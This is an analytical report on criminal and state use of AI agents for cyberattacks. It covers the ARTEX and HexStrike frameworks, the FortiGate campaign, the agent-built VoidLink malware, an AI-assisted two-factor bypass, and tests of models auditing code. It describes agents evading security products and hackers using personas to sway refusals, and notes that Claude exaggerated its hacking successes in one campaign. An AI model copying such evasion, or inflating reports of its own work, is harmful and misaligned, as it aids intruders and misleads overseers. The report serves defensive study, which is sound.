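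A careful human intruder does as little as possible, learns what normal activity on the network looks like, stays within it and may wait a week between steps. An agent that runs without restrictions instead tries something, reads the error message and tries variations until one works or it has nothing left to try. Each attempt can leave a line in a log. The agents also leave traces in their traffic and in the code they write, which makes the frameworks easier to detect.

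In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, report a compatible finding from different cases. They tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several kinds of platform. The agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. The study's subjects include reconnaissance, credential theft, lateral movement and a remote-access trojan, so the agents' work extended beyond the first break-in.

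Attackers' use of standard tools helps defenders somewhat, because security products already recognise many of them. But a tool leaves much the same record whether a person or an agent runs it, so investigators have to look for evidence of an agent in the sequence of tool use. Twenty different attempts in a minute, each adjusted to the previous error, would be hard for a person and unusual for a simple script. Any one of those attempts, seen alone, would not show who or what sent it.

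The trade also makes sense only if the attack is over before anybody responds. If the six-hour campaign had set off an alarm in its first ten minutes, but an analyst had not read it until the next morning, the credentials would already have been stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group used the phrase "machine-speed intrusions" in its October guidance on ARTEX, a public framework, and Hultquist told SiliconANGLE that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Easy detection protects a victim only if it quickly triggers a response, such as automatically locking an account.

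Speed matters much less to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years, so it is a little surprising that espionage groups are also building such systems. They may want agents mainly for the early work, when a noisy scan is one of thousands that every large organisation receives each day. They may then plan to take over by hand. GTG-1002's operators seem to have handed over their access for longer-term spying in roughly this way.

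Agents can also be hard to detect. The six-hour campaign hid its traffic behind its victim's addresses, and Anthropic has described Russian spies whose agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it. GTIG itself expects stealth to improve as the models and frameworks do. An operator could also sacrifice some speed for stealth by telling the agents to slow down.

"Trade stealth for velocity" may also not describe attackers' agents in general, because investigators find noisy systems more easily than quiet ones and exposed servers more easily than closed ones. If a group had built an agent that worked slowly and cleaned up after itself, the reports by Google and Unit 42 would either omit it or describe its activity as an ordinary intrusion by a patient human.

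## Ready-made agent frameworks and underground AI services

Many attackers avoid the work of writing their own agent, such as exploit_agent, or designing an attack framework, as the espionage group tried and failed to do with Gemini. Programmers have published free agent frameworks for penetration testing, and by the autumn of 2026 attackers had used them against banks, software suppliers and government bodies. Criminals can also pay for AI services made for them, although at least one of these turned out to be commercial models under another name.

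### What a framework supplies

A penetration-testing framework connects a model to the programs that testers already use, such as scanners. It can also record what the agents find, so that a password they discover is still available days later. Many frameworks include a web console where the operator sets the goal and watches progress. ARTEX, the framework that caused most of the alarm in late 2026, comes without a model, so the operator has to connect one.

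Software of this kind can make models much better at attacking networks. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* describes tests of Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general instructions into specific commands. Models with the toolkit took over five of ten practice networks completely and four more partly. Without it, they failed almost completely, probably because the models could often identify what to try next but got the details of a command wrong, and one such error can stop a long chain of steps.

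Anthropic expects this surrounding software to become what sets the most dangerous attackers apart. A free framework can't set anyone apart, since every rival can download it too, but it can make many mediocre attackers more capable. It also saves them maintenance, because other people fix bugs and add features.

Defenders can download the same code and learn what traces it leaves, so a skilled group with something to lose may prefer to write its own.

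Developers have ordinary reasons to publish these frameworks. Security testers have long shared their tools, and a popular project can earn its developer a reputation, help from other programmers and sometimes paying customers. Companies can also use a published framework to look for their own weaknesses before criminals do. ARTEX's developer said the tool was for authorised testing within a defined scope, meaning the list of systems the owner has agreed to let the tester attack. A framework can store such a list, but it cannot check whether the person who entered it had permission.

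### Six hundred firewalls

An attacker can also have a model write the parts an agent framework would supply. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. According to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud business AWS, the attacker was probably one person or a small group seeking money, with low-to-medium technical skill. AWS found the attacker's plans, programs and victims' data on a publicly accessible server.

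The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to write most of the tools and plans and the other for help when stuck inside a particular network. The number and variety of the programs would normally have suggested a team of developers. The programs were not very good, and AWS found that they failed in unusual conditions, but they could search for firewalls and sort the results.

Breaking into the firewalls required no exploit, because their owners had left the login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second authentication factor. Six hundred devices in 39 days is about 15 a day, which a script with a list of common passwords could manage without AI. The figure counts devices, and some organisations had several.

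AI probably mattered more in the next stage, when the attacker took complete databases of login credentials from several organisations and targeted their backup servers, as ransomware gangs do before they lock a victim's files. AWS does not report that ransomware followed.

The attacker did badly against well-defended networks. According to the notes on the server, attacks repeatedly failed because the owner had installed the patch, closed the connection the attack needed or used a version without the flaw. The notes on one victim describe its most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker could not compile a custom exploit or work out why one had failed, and usually moved on to an easier target. These notes are fairly trustworthy, because models that report on their own hacking tend to exaggerate their successes, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign, so an admission of failure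 is less likely to be invented.

The model's plans included time estimates and expected success rates, and their commands were technically accurate. But the attacker could not adapt when a network differed from the plan. An agent framework addresses this weakness because the model can try again without waiting for a person to understand the error. It can't make a patched server vulnerable, though, and several of the recorded failures were of that kind. A framework might have got this attacker further into the partly defended networks but made little difference in the best-defended ones.

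### HexStrike and Strix in East Asia

State-linked hackers use public frameworks too. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described a suspected China-linked actor that had used two of them against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One was HexStrike, which APT31 had mentioned to Gemini some months earlier. The actor connected HexStrike to a memory system that kept a lasting record of what the targets had online, and the agent used what it had learnt to choose its next scanning tool. The other, Strix, used several agents to look for flaws and check whether they were real.

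This is better evidence than the APT31 case, in which the only sign of HexStrike was a line in a prompt, because here the actor ran the frameworks against real organisations. GTIG concluded that the combination could search for weaknesses on a large scale with little human oversight, but it does not report a break-in or say how many flaws Strix confirmed.

A state-linked group could presumably afford to write its own framework, but using a public one saves money and gives investigators less evidence of who is responsible. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that in the summer of 2026, the attackers behind a campaign in Taiwan and a separate Chinese-speaking individual used the same underlying agent framework. An analyst who assumed the framework was unique to one group would have mistaken them for the same group.

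### ARTEX from release to the FBI alert

ARTEX's developer published the framework on GitHub, a code-sharing website, in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August and reports that the developer is a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. By the FBI's dates, attackers were using ARTEX within about a month of its release.

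The FBI names two campaigns. In one, financially motivated attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, which Microsoft attributed to Chinese state-backed hackers, attackers went through ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other companies' computers. The FBI's alert says this attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the text that the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to them. The safer reading is that the attackers tried to sign in to these systems and succeeded in an unknown number of cases.

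Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal access to AI models, then using that access to search for more. Others modified the framework before using it. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes how attackers used a version called AntiFox to look for passwords and get into companies' cloud systems. The word "hijacked" is a little misleading, because the attackers were running software that its makers had offered for testing.

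*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents at work. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for Google's cloud-security company Wiz, linked one operator with varying confidence to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator's agents tried stolen keys, sign-up pages and password resets at many organisations in parallel, and used more than 220 internet addresses against one target. In one successful attack, they started with a stolen login to a company's private code and gained full control of a group of its cloud servers.

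These agents labelled their work with words like "pentest" and numbered their tasks, so McCarthy and Ramati could use the rising numbers to match traces left at different victims. Wiz's ordinary detection rules, which do not depend on recognising a framework, also detected the activity. The operators probably cared little about stealth, since they left the labels in.

McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating ARTEX attacks as a single campaign, because many unrelated operators use the framework. Attackers have also used other public frameworks and general-purpose agent software not designed for hacking. Since the end of October, vendors had disclosed twenty more incidents that Wiz considered related, and requests for Wiz's investigators had tripled. Wiz sells protection against these attacks, but the rise in requests is consistent with the wider reports it cites of overloaded investigators.

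### What the FBI alert adds

On 8 October, after reports of misuse, the developer denied responsibility for any crimes and made the project unavailable. The FBI, which issued its alert on 13 November, found that this had not stopped the project from spreading. Other people had kept copies, translated them and made their own versions, and there was also a commercial version, ARTEX PRO.

According to the FBI's alert, some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours, but the FBI gives neither an average time nor the number of failed attempts. It also reports that ARTEX does especially well on neglected systems such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees. An agent can work through a list of 300 such pages, most of which a human intruder would probably skip out of boredom.

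The alert also contains evidence that defences can stop the agents. It reports that security software on victims' machines blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a Windows network. This resembles the FortiGate attacker's experience, but the FBI doesn't report how often it happened.

The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. This is plausible, given what the FortiGate attacker did with less. But the alert doesn't identify any specific unskilled user, and the ConnectWise attackers were probably not beginners. State-backed hackers and amateurs may get very different results from the same framework.

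Most of the attackers' copies of ARTEX that investigators examined used Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards against such work. The usage records of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore cover only part of what ARTEX's operators do. The evidence about ARTEX comes from victims and the operators' servers.

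The alert came out during a run of major failures in the United States, including a Microsoft 365 outage and a nationwide halt to flights, and some readers linked them to ARTEX. Stanton (2026) reported four days later in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence connected the outages with ARTEX.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks and adds law enforcement agencies to the targets. "Super intelligence" is the government's current term for AI and does not mean that the attackers have anything beyond ordinary language models. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that people still pick the targets and supervise the agents, and that the notice does not include an incident count.

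### What a count of consoles shows

Without a count of attacks, many reports have counted consoles instead. Every copy of ARTEX shows the same small icon in a web browser, so researchers can search records of the public internet for that icon. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 consoles from a search covering 1 June to 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer removed the code.

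Other published counts are much lower. In early November, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reported 1,465 exposed copies found by Censys, a company that scans the internet, and the FBI gave a figure of over 1,600. These are compatible with the larger number because it includes every console seen over nearly six months, and half of the consoles stayed reachable for no more than eight days. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the search, so use had also grown quickly since Lake's count.

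The total overstates the number of operators because the researchers counted internet addresses, so a console moved to a new server counts twice. Many consoles also belong to security researchers and companies' own testers, who had good reason to try ARTEX once it was in the news. However, the search could not find consoles behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would put one.

An exposed console also doesn't prove that its owner attacked anyone. The owner may have tried ARTEX for an evening and never used it again, or may have used it to attack 30 organisations. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that attackers used at least a tenth of the exposed copies found by early November alongside other malicious tools. A tenth of 1,465 is about 150 copies. This is a useful rough minimum, although professional testers keep much the same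 tools on their servers. The same share may not hold for all 8,427, because the people who rushed to install ARTEX after the press coverage may have been a different group.

Of the consoles with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese and 19% in English. The language depends on which version someone installed, so it doesn't show who the operators are.

The count is good evidence that the removal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading. An English translation appeared on the day of the removal, and by 24 November other programmers had copied it more than 6,900 times on GitHub. The count is weaker evidence that the removal made ARTEX spread faster. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, so nearly all of the 831 that had appeared by 8 October must date from the five weeks or so before the removal, a rate of roughly 140 a week and rising. Afterwards, between 900 and 1,300 appeared each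 week, but news coverage could explain much of the increase. On 20 November, a week after the FBI alert, people copied the English version about 700 times.

Exposed consoles also explain why researchers know so much about ARTEX. It put its console on the open internet by default, and many operators never changed the setting. In one case, the Wiz researchers could compare the victim's records with the operator's leaked logs. Careful operators are missing from this evidence, as they are from the Talos logs.

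### Xanthorox and other paid services

Free frameworks compete with an underground market in AI for criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, one of the products sold there, ran on commercial models, although its sellers presented it as a custom model. GTIG also found that threat actors struggle to develop their own models.

It is far easier for a criminal business to put a new name and a web page on top of somebody else's model than to train its own. Training a capable model takes a great deal of computing power, data and expertise, and even a criminal business that had all three would have to keep up with companies that spend billions.

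Buyers were misled about what they were paying for, but such a service can still be useful. It may appeal to criminals who don't want an account with an AI company or whose accounts keep getting closed. The buyer then depends on both the AI company, which can cut off the service by closing the seller's accounts, and the seller, who may be able to read everything the buyer asks for. That is a risk when the seller is also a criminal.

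Xanthorox is also an example of why advertisements are poor evidence of what criminals can do. Its seller advertised a custom hacking model, which shows that the seller expected demand for one, but an examination of the product revealed that the model did not exist.

By the end of 2026, attackers had less reason to pay for repackaged models because they could combine a free framework with a cheap model or one that ran on their own hardware, as many ARTEX operators seem to have done. Sellers may have to offer something else, such as stolen access to better models or help for customers who can't get the free software to work.

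### Publishing frameworks or holding them back

Defenders can put these frameworks to good use by testing their own networks. In December the FBI advised organisations to start automated testing, because an occasional penetration test only measures how well they would withstand attackers working at human speed. It did not recommend a particular tool. A large bank can pay for one, but a small hospital may be able to test itself this way only if someone publishes a framework for free.

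Publishing a framework's code also makes attacks easier to recognise. Because anyone could examine ARTEX's code, the FBI could tell organisations what traces it leaves, and researchers could count its consoles. When attackers write their own framework, defenders have nothing to study until an operator makes a mistake. This advantage is limited because anyone can change a public framework. The Hacker News cites a study of 184 copies from 11 altered versions of ARTEX, whose agents replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. Lists of known addresses are therefore out of date almost as soon as a company publishes them.

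One argument against publishing these frameworks is that attackers benefit sooner than defenders. A hospital that runs a framework and finds twelve weaknesses has to fix them all, perhaps by replacing a system that its staff use every day, while an attacker needs only one of them. Defenders also have to know that the framework exists and find someone to run it, while the attackers in this case needed about a month.

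Defenders of publication can argue that attackers would have managed anyway, which is convincing for skilled attackers but less so for unskilled ones. HexStrike and Strix were already available when ARTEX came out, and the criminal in Mandiant's six-hour case built a working system from a coding chatbot and some text files. But the FortiGate attacker could run existing tools and could not repair them when they failed. Many operators also left ARTEX's console open to the internet, which suggests that a fair number of them could install a framework but would have had trouble writing one.

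The growth of ARTEX also suggests that one more framework can make a difference. It was the newest of its kind, and within a few months it was by far the most widely deployed. Either it was better or easier to use than the older ones, or publicity attracted people who had never tried any of them. Either way, its release added users, though nobody knows how many were criminals.

A developer can't undo the publication of a framework. ARTEX's developer withdrew it after about ten weeks, which was far too late. Making a framework closed-source does not restrict it much either if anyone can buy it, and the FBI lists the commercial version of ARTEX among the ways attackers can still get the software. To restrict access, developers would have to check who their customers are from the first day, and even then a customer could leak a copy. Anthropic makes such checks for the riskier security work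 with Claude.

Holding back a framework that adds little to those already public would mostly inconvenience honest testers. Restriction is easier to justify when a new framework is clearly better than the free ones, because vetted testers could use it for some months before attackers had anything as good. How long that lead would last depends on how quickly attackers can have a model write an equivalent, and Cisco Talos already expects AI to write much of the code for such frameworks.

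## What finished malware and exploit code reveals

Sometimes defenders have only the finished program, with no server to search or prompts to read. Analysts then have to work out from the code whether a model wrote it. They can often make a good case that one did, but the code rarely shows whether the model was an agent or a chatbot.

### Signs of a model

Models tend to write code as if they were teaching it. They add comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores) to lines that need no explanation, and they include help menus and messages that report each successful step. A criminal writing a tool for private use has little reason to include these, so they can be signs that a model wrote the code. A compiler drops the comments when it turns the programmer's text into instructions for the processor, but it usually keeps the messages that the program prints. A Python script normally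 runs from the original text, so its comments remain.

In the May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) describes two programs that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. CANFAIL contains blocks of code that do nothing, probably to hide the harmful part, and comments that identify those blocks as unused. GTIG concluded that the hackers had probably asked a model for filler code and that the model had written the comments. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. This repetition is weaker evidence that a model was used, since a person can paste the same line 32 times.

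Traces of a particular AI product in code are more reliable evidence of AI use than the code's style. In February, GTIG described COINBAIT, a set of fake web pages for stealing cryptocurrency logins. Its code used a component from a commercial service that builds websites from written requests, and loaded images from the same service. But GTIG also saw some evidence that several criminal groups could obtain COINBAIT as a service, so criminals who used it may not have used AI themselves.

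Several signs in one file can also be weaker evidence than they seem. A single request for well-documented code may produce both the comments and the help menu, so finding both adds little to finding one.

### The two-factor bypass

The May report also describes the first zero-day exploit that GTIG believed a threat actor had developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals were planning together to use it against many targets. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. GTIG did not name the tool or the criminals.

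GTIG had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit, based on the structure and content of the code. The script had many educational comments, detailed help menus and a textbook layout. It also included a severity score that GTIG says a model made up. Software flaws normally get a score from 0 to 10 when they are catalogued, but the maker of the affected software didn't yet know about this one, so there should have been no official score to copy. A person could have calculated one from the public formula, but would have had little reason to do so for a private attack tool.

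The invented score is better evidence that AI wrote the code than the layout is. GTIG says the layout is characteristic of models' training data, but people wrote much of that data, and a careful beginner who learnt from the same textbooks might write similar code. GTIG doesn't report how often it sees these features in exploits that people wrote without AI.

These signs are evidence of who or what wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*, reported that Google had found evidence that the hackers used a model to discover the flaw, but did not describe that evidence. GTIG's published argument is mainly that models are good at finding this type of flaw. "High confidence" therefore seems well justified for the claim that a model wrote the code,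 but less so for the claim that a model found the flaw, unless GTIG has unpublished evidence. There is also no public evidence that an agent was involved, whereas GTIG found the agent system itself in the exploit_agent case.

The flaw came from a mistaken trust assumption. The tool's developer had hard-coded an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second proof of identity. Fuzzers and static analysers tend to miss this kind of mistake because the program runs exactly as written. A model can notice the contradiction. An experienced human reviewer could too, but might have to read thousands of dull lines of code first. Controlled tests are needed to measure how often models succeed.

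The exploit only worked for someone who already had a valid username and password. This would have protected organisations whose passwords had not leaked, but it would have done less to prevent a mass attack, because some criminals already hold large collections of stolen passwords, as Recon's owner did. The second proof of identity is there largely to stop someone from logging in with a stolen password alone, so bypassing it would have made many old stolen passwords useful again.

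Google found the exploit before the planned attack and told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Day 2FA Bypass for Mass Exploitation* (2026). Google also notified law enforcement. O'Brien reports that Google disrupted the operation before it did any damage, but GTIG wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

Nothing published suggests that an AI company's safeguards helped stop the campaign. Google said the model was most likely neither Gemini nor Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to a small group of trusted organisations. Hultquist told O'Brien that the era of AI-driven exploitation was "already here". In May, one exploit that may never have reached a victim was weak evidence for that claim, but the WordPress exploit that Anthropic described in September did work on victims' sites.

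### VoidLink before and after the leak

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers. It has more than 30 plug-in modules and can hide deep inside the operating system. The security company Check Point first described it on 13 January 2026 and attributed it to "Chinese-affiliated developers". The quality of the code suggested that a coordinated team had worked on it for months.

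Three days later, *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, estimated a 70 to 80 percent probability that the developers had used AI. Sysdig had examined the malware itself and found perfectly uniform debugging messages, the placeholder name "John Doe" and the same version number on many components. It thought the most likely author was a skilled Chinese-speaking developer who had designed the malware and used AI for the routine parts.

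On 20 January, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) described planning documents and source code that the developer had left in an open directory on a server. These files allowed a rare check on Sysdig's estimate. Sysdig was right that AI had been involved but probably underestimated its share, since Check Point concluded that a coding agent wrote almost all of the code, probably under one person's direction. Sysdig had also counted the precise Chinese comments as evidence of human expertise, but Check Point judged that a model had written the leaked planning documents, which were also in Chinese.

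The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, set out 20 weeks of work for three teams, which Check Point believes existed only on paper. The documents also included detailed rules for writing the code, and the recovered source followed them so closely that Check Point had little doubt the agent had worked from them. According to a test report dated 4 December, the malware already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. By then somebody had also submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, which helps confirm when a version existed, but not when the work began.

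If all 88,000 lines were new, the agent produced about 12,600 a day, far more than one person could write. But models often write verbose code, so a line count exaggerates how much work they saved. The developer also seems to have given the agent a small existing program, which it then rewrote.

Check Point's researchers tested the method by giving the leaked plans to a model in the same coding software. Working stage by stage, the model produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This is good evidence that a model can build such malware from a detailed plan, but weaker evidence that a model wrote the original, because human programmers following such detailed plans would also write similar code.

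### How quickly, and by how many people?

The claim that AI wrote most of VoidLink is better supported than the claim that one developer took it from an idea to working malware in under a week. Cisco Talos knew of several victims going back to September, two months before the earliest plan. Talos thinks those victims had version 1.0 and that the leaked documents describe version 2.0. If so, that week's work produced a new version of malware that was already in use. This could fit Check Point's finding that the agent started from existing code, although Check Point calls that code minimal.

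Talos still considers the development fast, citing a timeline of about two months that it thinks a small team could hardly have met without AI. It also writes that development "seems to be split into teams", but doesn't say whether it has evidence for this beyond the plans. The attackers Talos saw using VoidLink had some of its source code but didn't appear to use AI in their break-ins. One person may therefore have used an agent to build the malware for others.

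Talos could not rule out that the break-ins were authorised security exercises. VoidLink logs its operators' actions and has a view-only account for their supervisors. These features would be less useful to a criminal gang than to a company that is legally accountable for its work.

Analysts also disagree about the developer's skill. Downing's *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, found that the compiled program's start-up messages number its phases up to eight but skip seven and use five twice. Downing took this as a sign that a model had written the parts in response to separate prompts and that nobody had checked the result carefully. Professional malware developers also normally remove start-up messages like these. Check Point, by contrast, saw a capable developer with a disciplined method.

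Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* takes a position between the two. Elastic, another security company, obtained source code for the part that hides the malware. It found comments explaining what an experienced programmer would consider obvious, but also ten successive versions of one component and copies built for particular systems. It concluded that a person had set the requirements and tested the code while a model wrote and corrected it. Repeated testing is weaker evidence of a person than it once was, because coding agents test their work too.

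Elastic also treats server addresses in the instructions for one tool as a sign of use against real targets. Downing and Sysdig identify one of these addresses as VoidLink's own control server. The developer may have been testing the tool on that machine, so the victims Talos reported are much better evidence that somebody used VoidLink in attacks.

These views of the developer's skill can be reconciled, because someone can know what good malware needs to do and still use it without reading its 88,000 lines of code. Several operators in the Talos logs likewise knew their trade better than they knew programming.

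### False alarms and missed cases

Signs that AI wrote a program don't distinguish malware from legitimate software. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI wrote as much as 30 percent of the company's code, according to a news story cited in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025). The share has surely grown at many companies since then. Elastic Security Labs labelled one of its own scripts for detecting VoidLink as "generated". Security software that blocked programs for seeming AI-written would block many legitimate ones.

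Analysts can also mistake copied code for evidence that a hacker used AI. Hackers often copy open-source code, and if its original author used a model to write it, the copied part may show signs of AI even when the hacker wrote the rest by hand.

A lack of visible signs of AI use is not evidence that people wrote the code. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) recommends assuming that malware developers used AI even when nothing in the code suggests it. Check Point learnt about an AI agent's role in developing the VoidLink malware from a mistake by the developer, not from the malware itself.

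The chance that a model wrote a given malware sample depends partly on how much malware models write overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of model-written malware contains teaching comments, compared with 5 percent of human-written malware. If models write a tenth of all malware, a sample with such comments has a 57 percent chance of being model-written. If models write half, the chance is 92 percent. If they write nine-tenths, it is 99 percent, but a sample without the comments still has a 79 percent chance of being model-written. An analyst therefore needs to know what share of malware models write, and nobody has a good figure for that.

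Automated methods may find patterns that people miss. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* reports that structural patterns in model-written JavaScript can be used to identify which model wrote it with high accuracy. Malware is probably harder to attribute, because it may be compiled or combine the work of several people and models.

Coding style can also change. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could disguise code from a classifier trained to recognise its author. The results depended heavily on the instructions, and the models had difficulty keeping the code working. Both models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

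The publicly known cases probably overrepresent careless hackers, as exposed servers do. According to Check Point Research, the solid evidence of AI-generated malware before VoidLink came mainly from inexperienced hackers or from malware that largely copied existing tools.

### Malware that contains a prompt

A prompt inside malware is a much clearer sign of AI than a tidy comment, but it is weak evidence that an agent developed the malware. It shows what the malware does when it runs, and a programmer can write a request to a model by hand in a few lines. HONESTCUE, which GTIG found in September 2025, requests code from Gemini while it runs and uses that code to download and start another piece of malware. GTIG thinks it was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group with modest skills, partly because a single VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different versions.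 The operators of PROMPTSPY, the Android malware that uses a model to choose taps and swipes, can probably give it different goals, because GTIG found that the goal is separate from the fixed prompt. But its agent operates a victim's phone and doesn't write malware or look for flaws in software.

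## Controlled tests of personas, code auditing and exploit writing

Hackers' prompt logs contain only the answers a model gave with an expert persona, so they can't show whether the persona helped. Researchers can ask the same questions with and without a persona and compare the answers. They can also have a model search a program whose flaws they can confirm, then count what it missed and what it got wrong. These tests now cover most of the abilities attackers want from AI, though under conditions that differ from a real attack.

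### Does an expert persona improve the answers?

In *Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report from the Wharton business school, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues gave six OpenAI and Google models hard multiple-choice questions, with and without a line telling the model that it was a world-class expert. They used 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and another 300 on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

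On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model. The only significant gain came when the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as a young child, which raised its score by almost ten percentage points. They attributed this to a quirk of that model. On the other set of questions, expert personas didn't improve five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained about nine points from an engineering persona, but its successor did not. When the researchers made Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert in the wrong subject, it refused to answer more than ten times out of 25, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

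Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. Personas also lowered coding scores by 0.65 points out of ten, but raised scores for extracting information from a text by the same amount. Models trained to reason step by step did better at coding with a persona on any subject, so the extra text probably helped them more than the expertise did.

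Personas had a larger effect on refusals. When Hu and colleagues told models to act as a safety monitor, the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. This makes it more plausible that hackers use personas to influence what a model will agree to do, as Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) suspects. But the safety monitor role encourages refusals, and the result doesn't show that a security expert persona would reduce them.

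These experiments mostly tested what the models know, but a code auditor also has to decide what to look for. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a program may get advice about its layout, and a security role at least makes clear what kind of problem the user has in mind. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) offers some evidence that this helps. It describes an experiment that separately varied the request and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before any request. When both were neutral, Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8% of the cases it should have caught. A security-oriented system prompt alone raised this to 98.5%, while a security-oriented request alone raised it only to 67.4%. Using both gave 85.7%, which was worse than using the system prompt alone.

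These percentages mean little without the number of false alarms, because a model could catch every flaw by flagging everything. Still, the difference between the two positions implies that the Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos study, who wrote a persona into an agent's configuration files, probably gave it more influence than a hacker who types one into a chat.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports the experiment closest to what UNC2814 and UNC795 wanted. Four models searched a real program for security flaws, first with a minimal prompt and then with a longer one that included a security role, a table of common flaw types and advice on avoiding false alarms. Confirmed flaws per run rose from 80 to 86.5 for GPT-5.5, the best of the four, and from 30.5 to 71.5 for GLM-5.1, a weaker Chinese model.

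The role was only one part of the longer prompt, so nobody can tell what it contributed by itself. GLM-5.1's runs also cost more than five times as much with the longer prompt, which suggests that the model found more partly because it worked for longer. A hacker with one of the best models would apparently gain little from the longer prompt, and less from the persona alone. The table of flaws is similar to, but much smaller than, the collection of 85,000 WooYun cases that hackers tried in 2026, so the weaker models' gains mildly support the idea of using such a collection. More material doesn't always help, though. When Galea Curmi and Wilde expanded the longer prompt with a map of how the program's functions connect, only the weakest model improved.

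### Finding flaws in real programs

Before 2026, the largest test of automatic code auditing was a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted, and tried to repair them without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found 37%.

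The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. This is better evidence of their usefulness, because planted flaws may be easier to notice than accidental ones. After the final, DARPA paid the finalists to look for more, and by March 2026 they had found 83, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Galea Curmi and Wilde's main experiment, from October 2026, tested 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, all on one program that companies use to manage their access to language models. The program's code was public, but its flaws were not. This reduced the risk, present in older tests, that a model would simply remember a flaw it had read about in training.

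The researchers confirmed 265 distinct security flaws across two runs of each combination. The most productive model, GLM-5.3, found 121 per run, less than half of the total. Two runs of the model with the best coverage found only 60% of the total, and about one flaw in seven turned up with just one model. An attacker or defender who wants to find most of a program's flaws therefore needs several models, or at least several attempts.

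Many of the flaws were of the kind that GTIG expects language models to be good at finding. The largest group, 68 flaws, consisted of ways around rules that the program was supposed to enforce. Another 25 were failures to check who a user was or what the user was allowed to do. The two-factor bypass that criminals planned to use in 2026 relied on a similar mistake. These results show that even models costing a few cents per confirmed finding can find mistakes of this type, though they don't prove that a model found the one behind the bypass.

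Finding a confirmed flaw cost between about one cent and $2.90, depending on the model. The expensive models were not consistently better at finding flaws. Their main advantage was wasting less of the user's time. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 34.5% of the reported security flaws were false, uncertain or impossible to demonstrate, and OpenAI's better models were near the bottom of that range.

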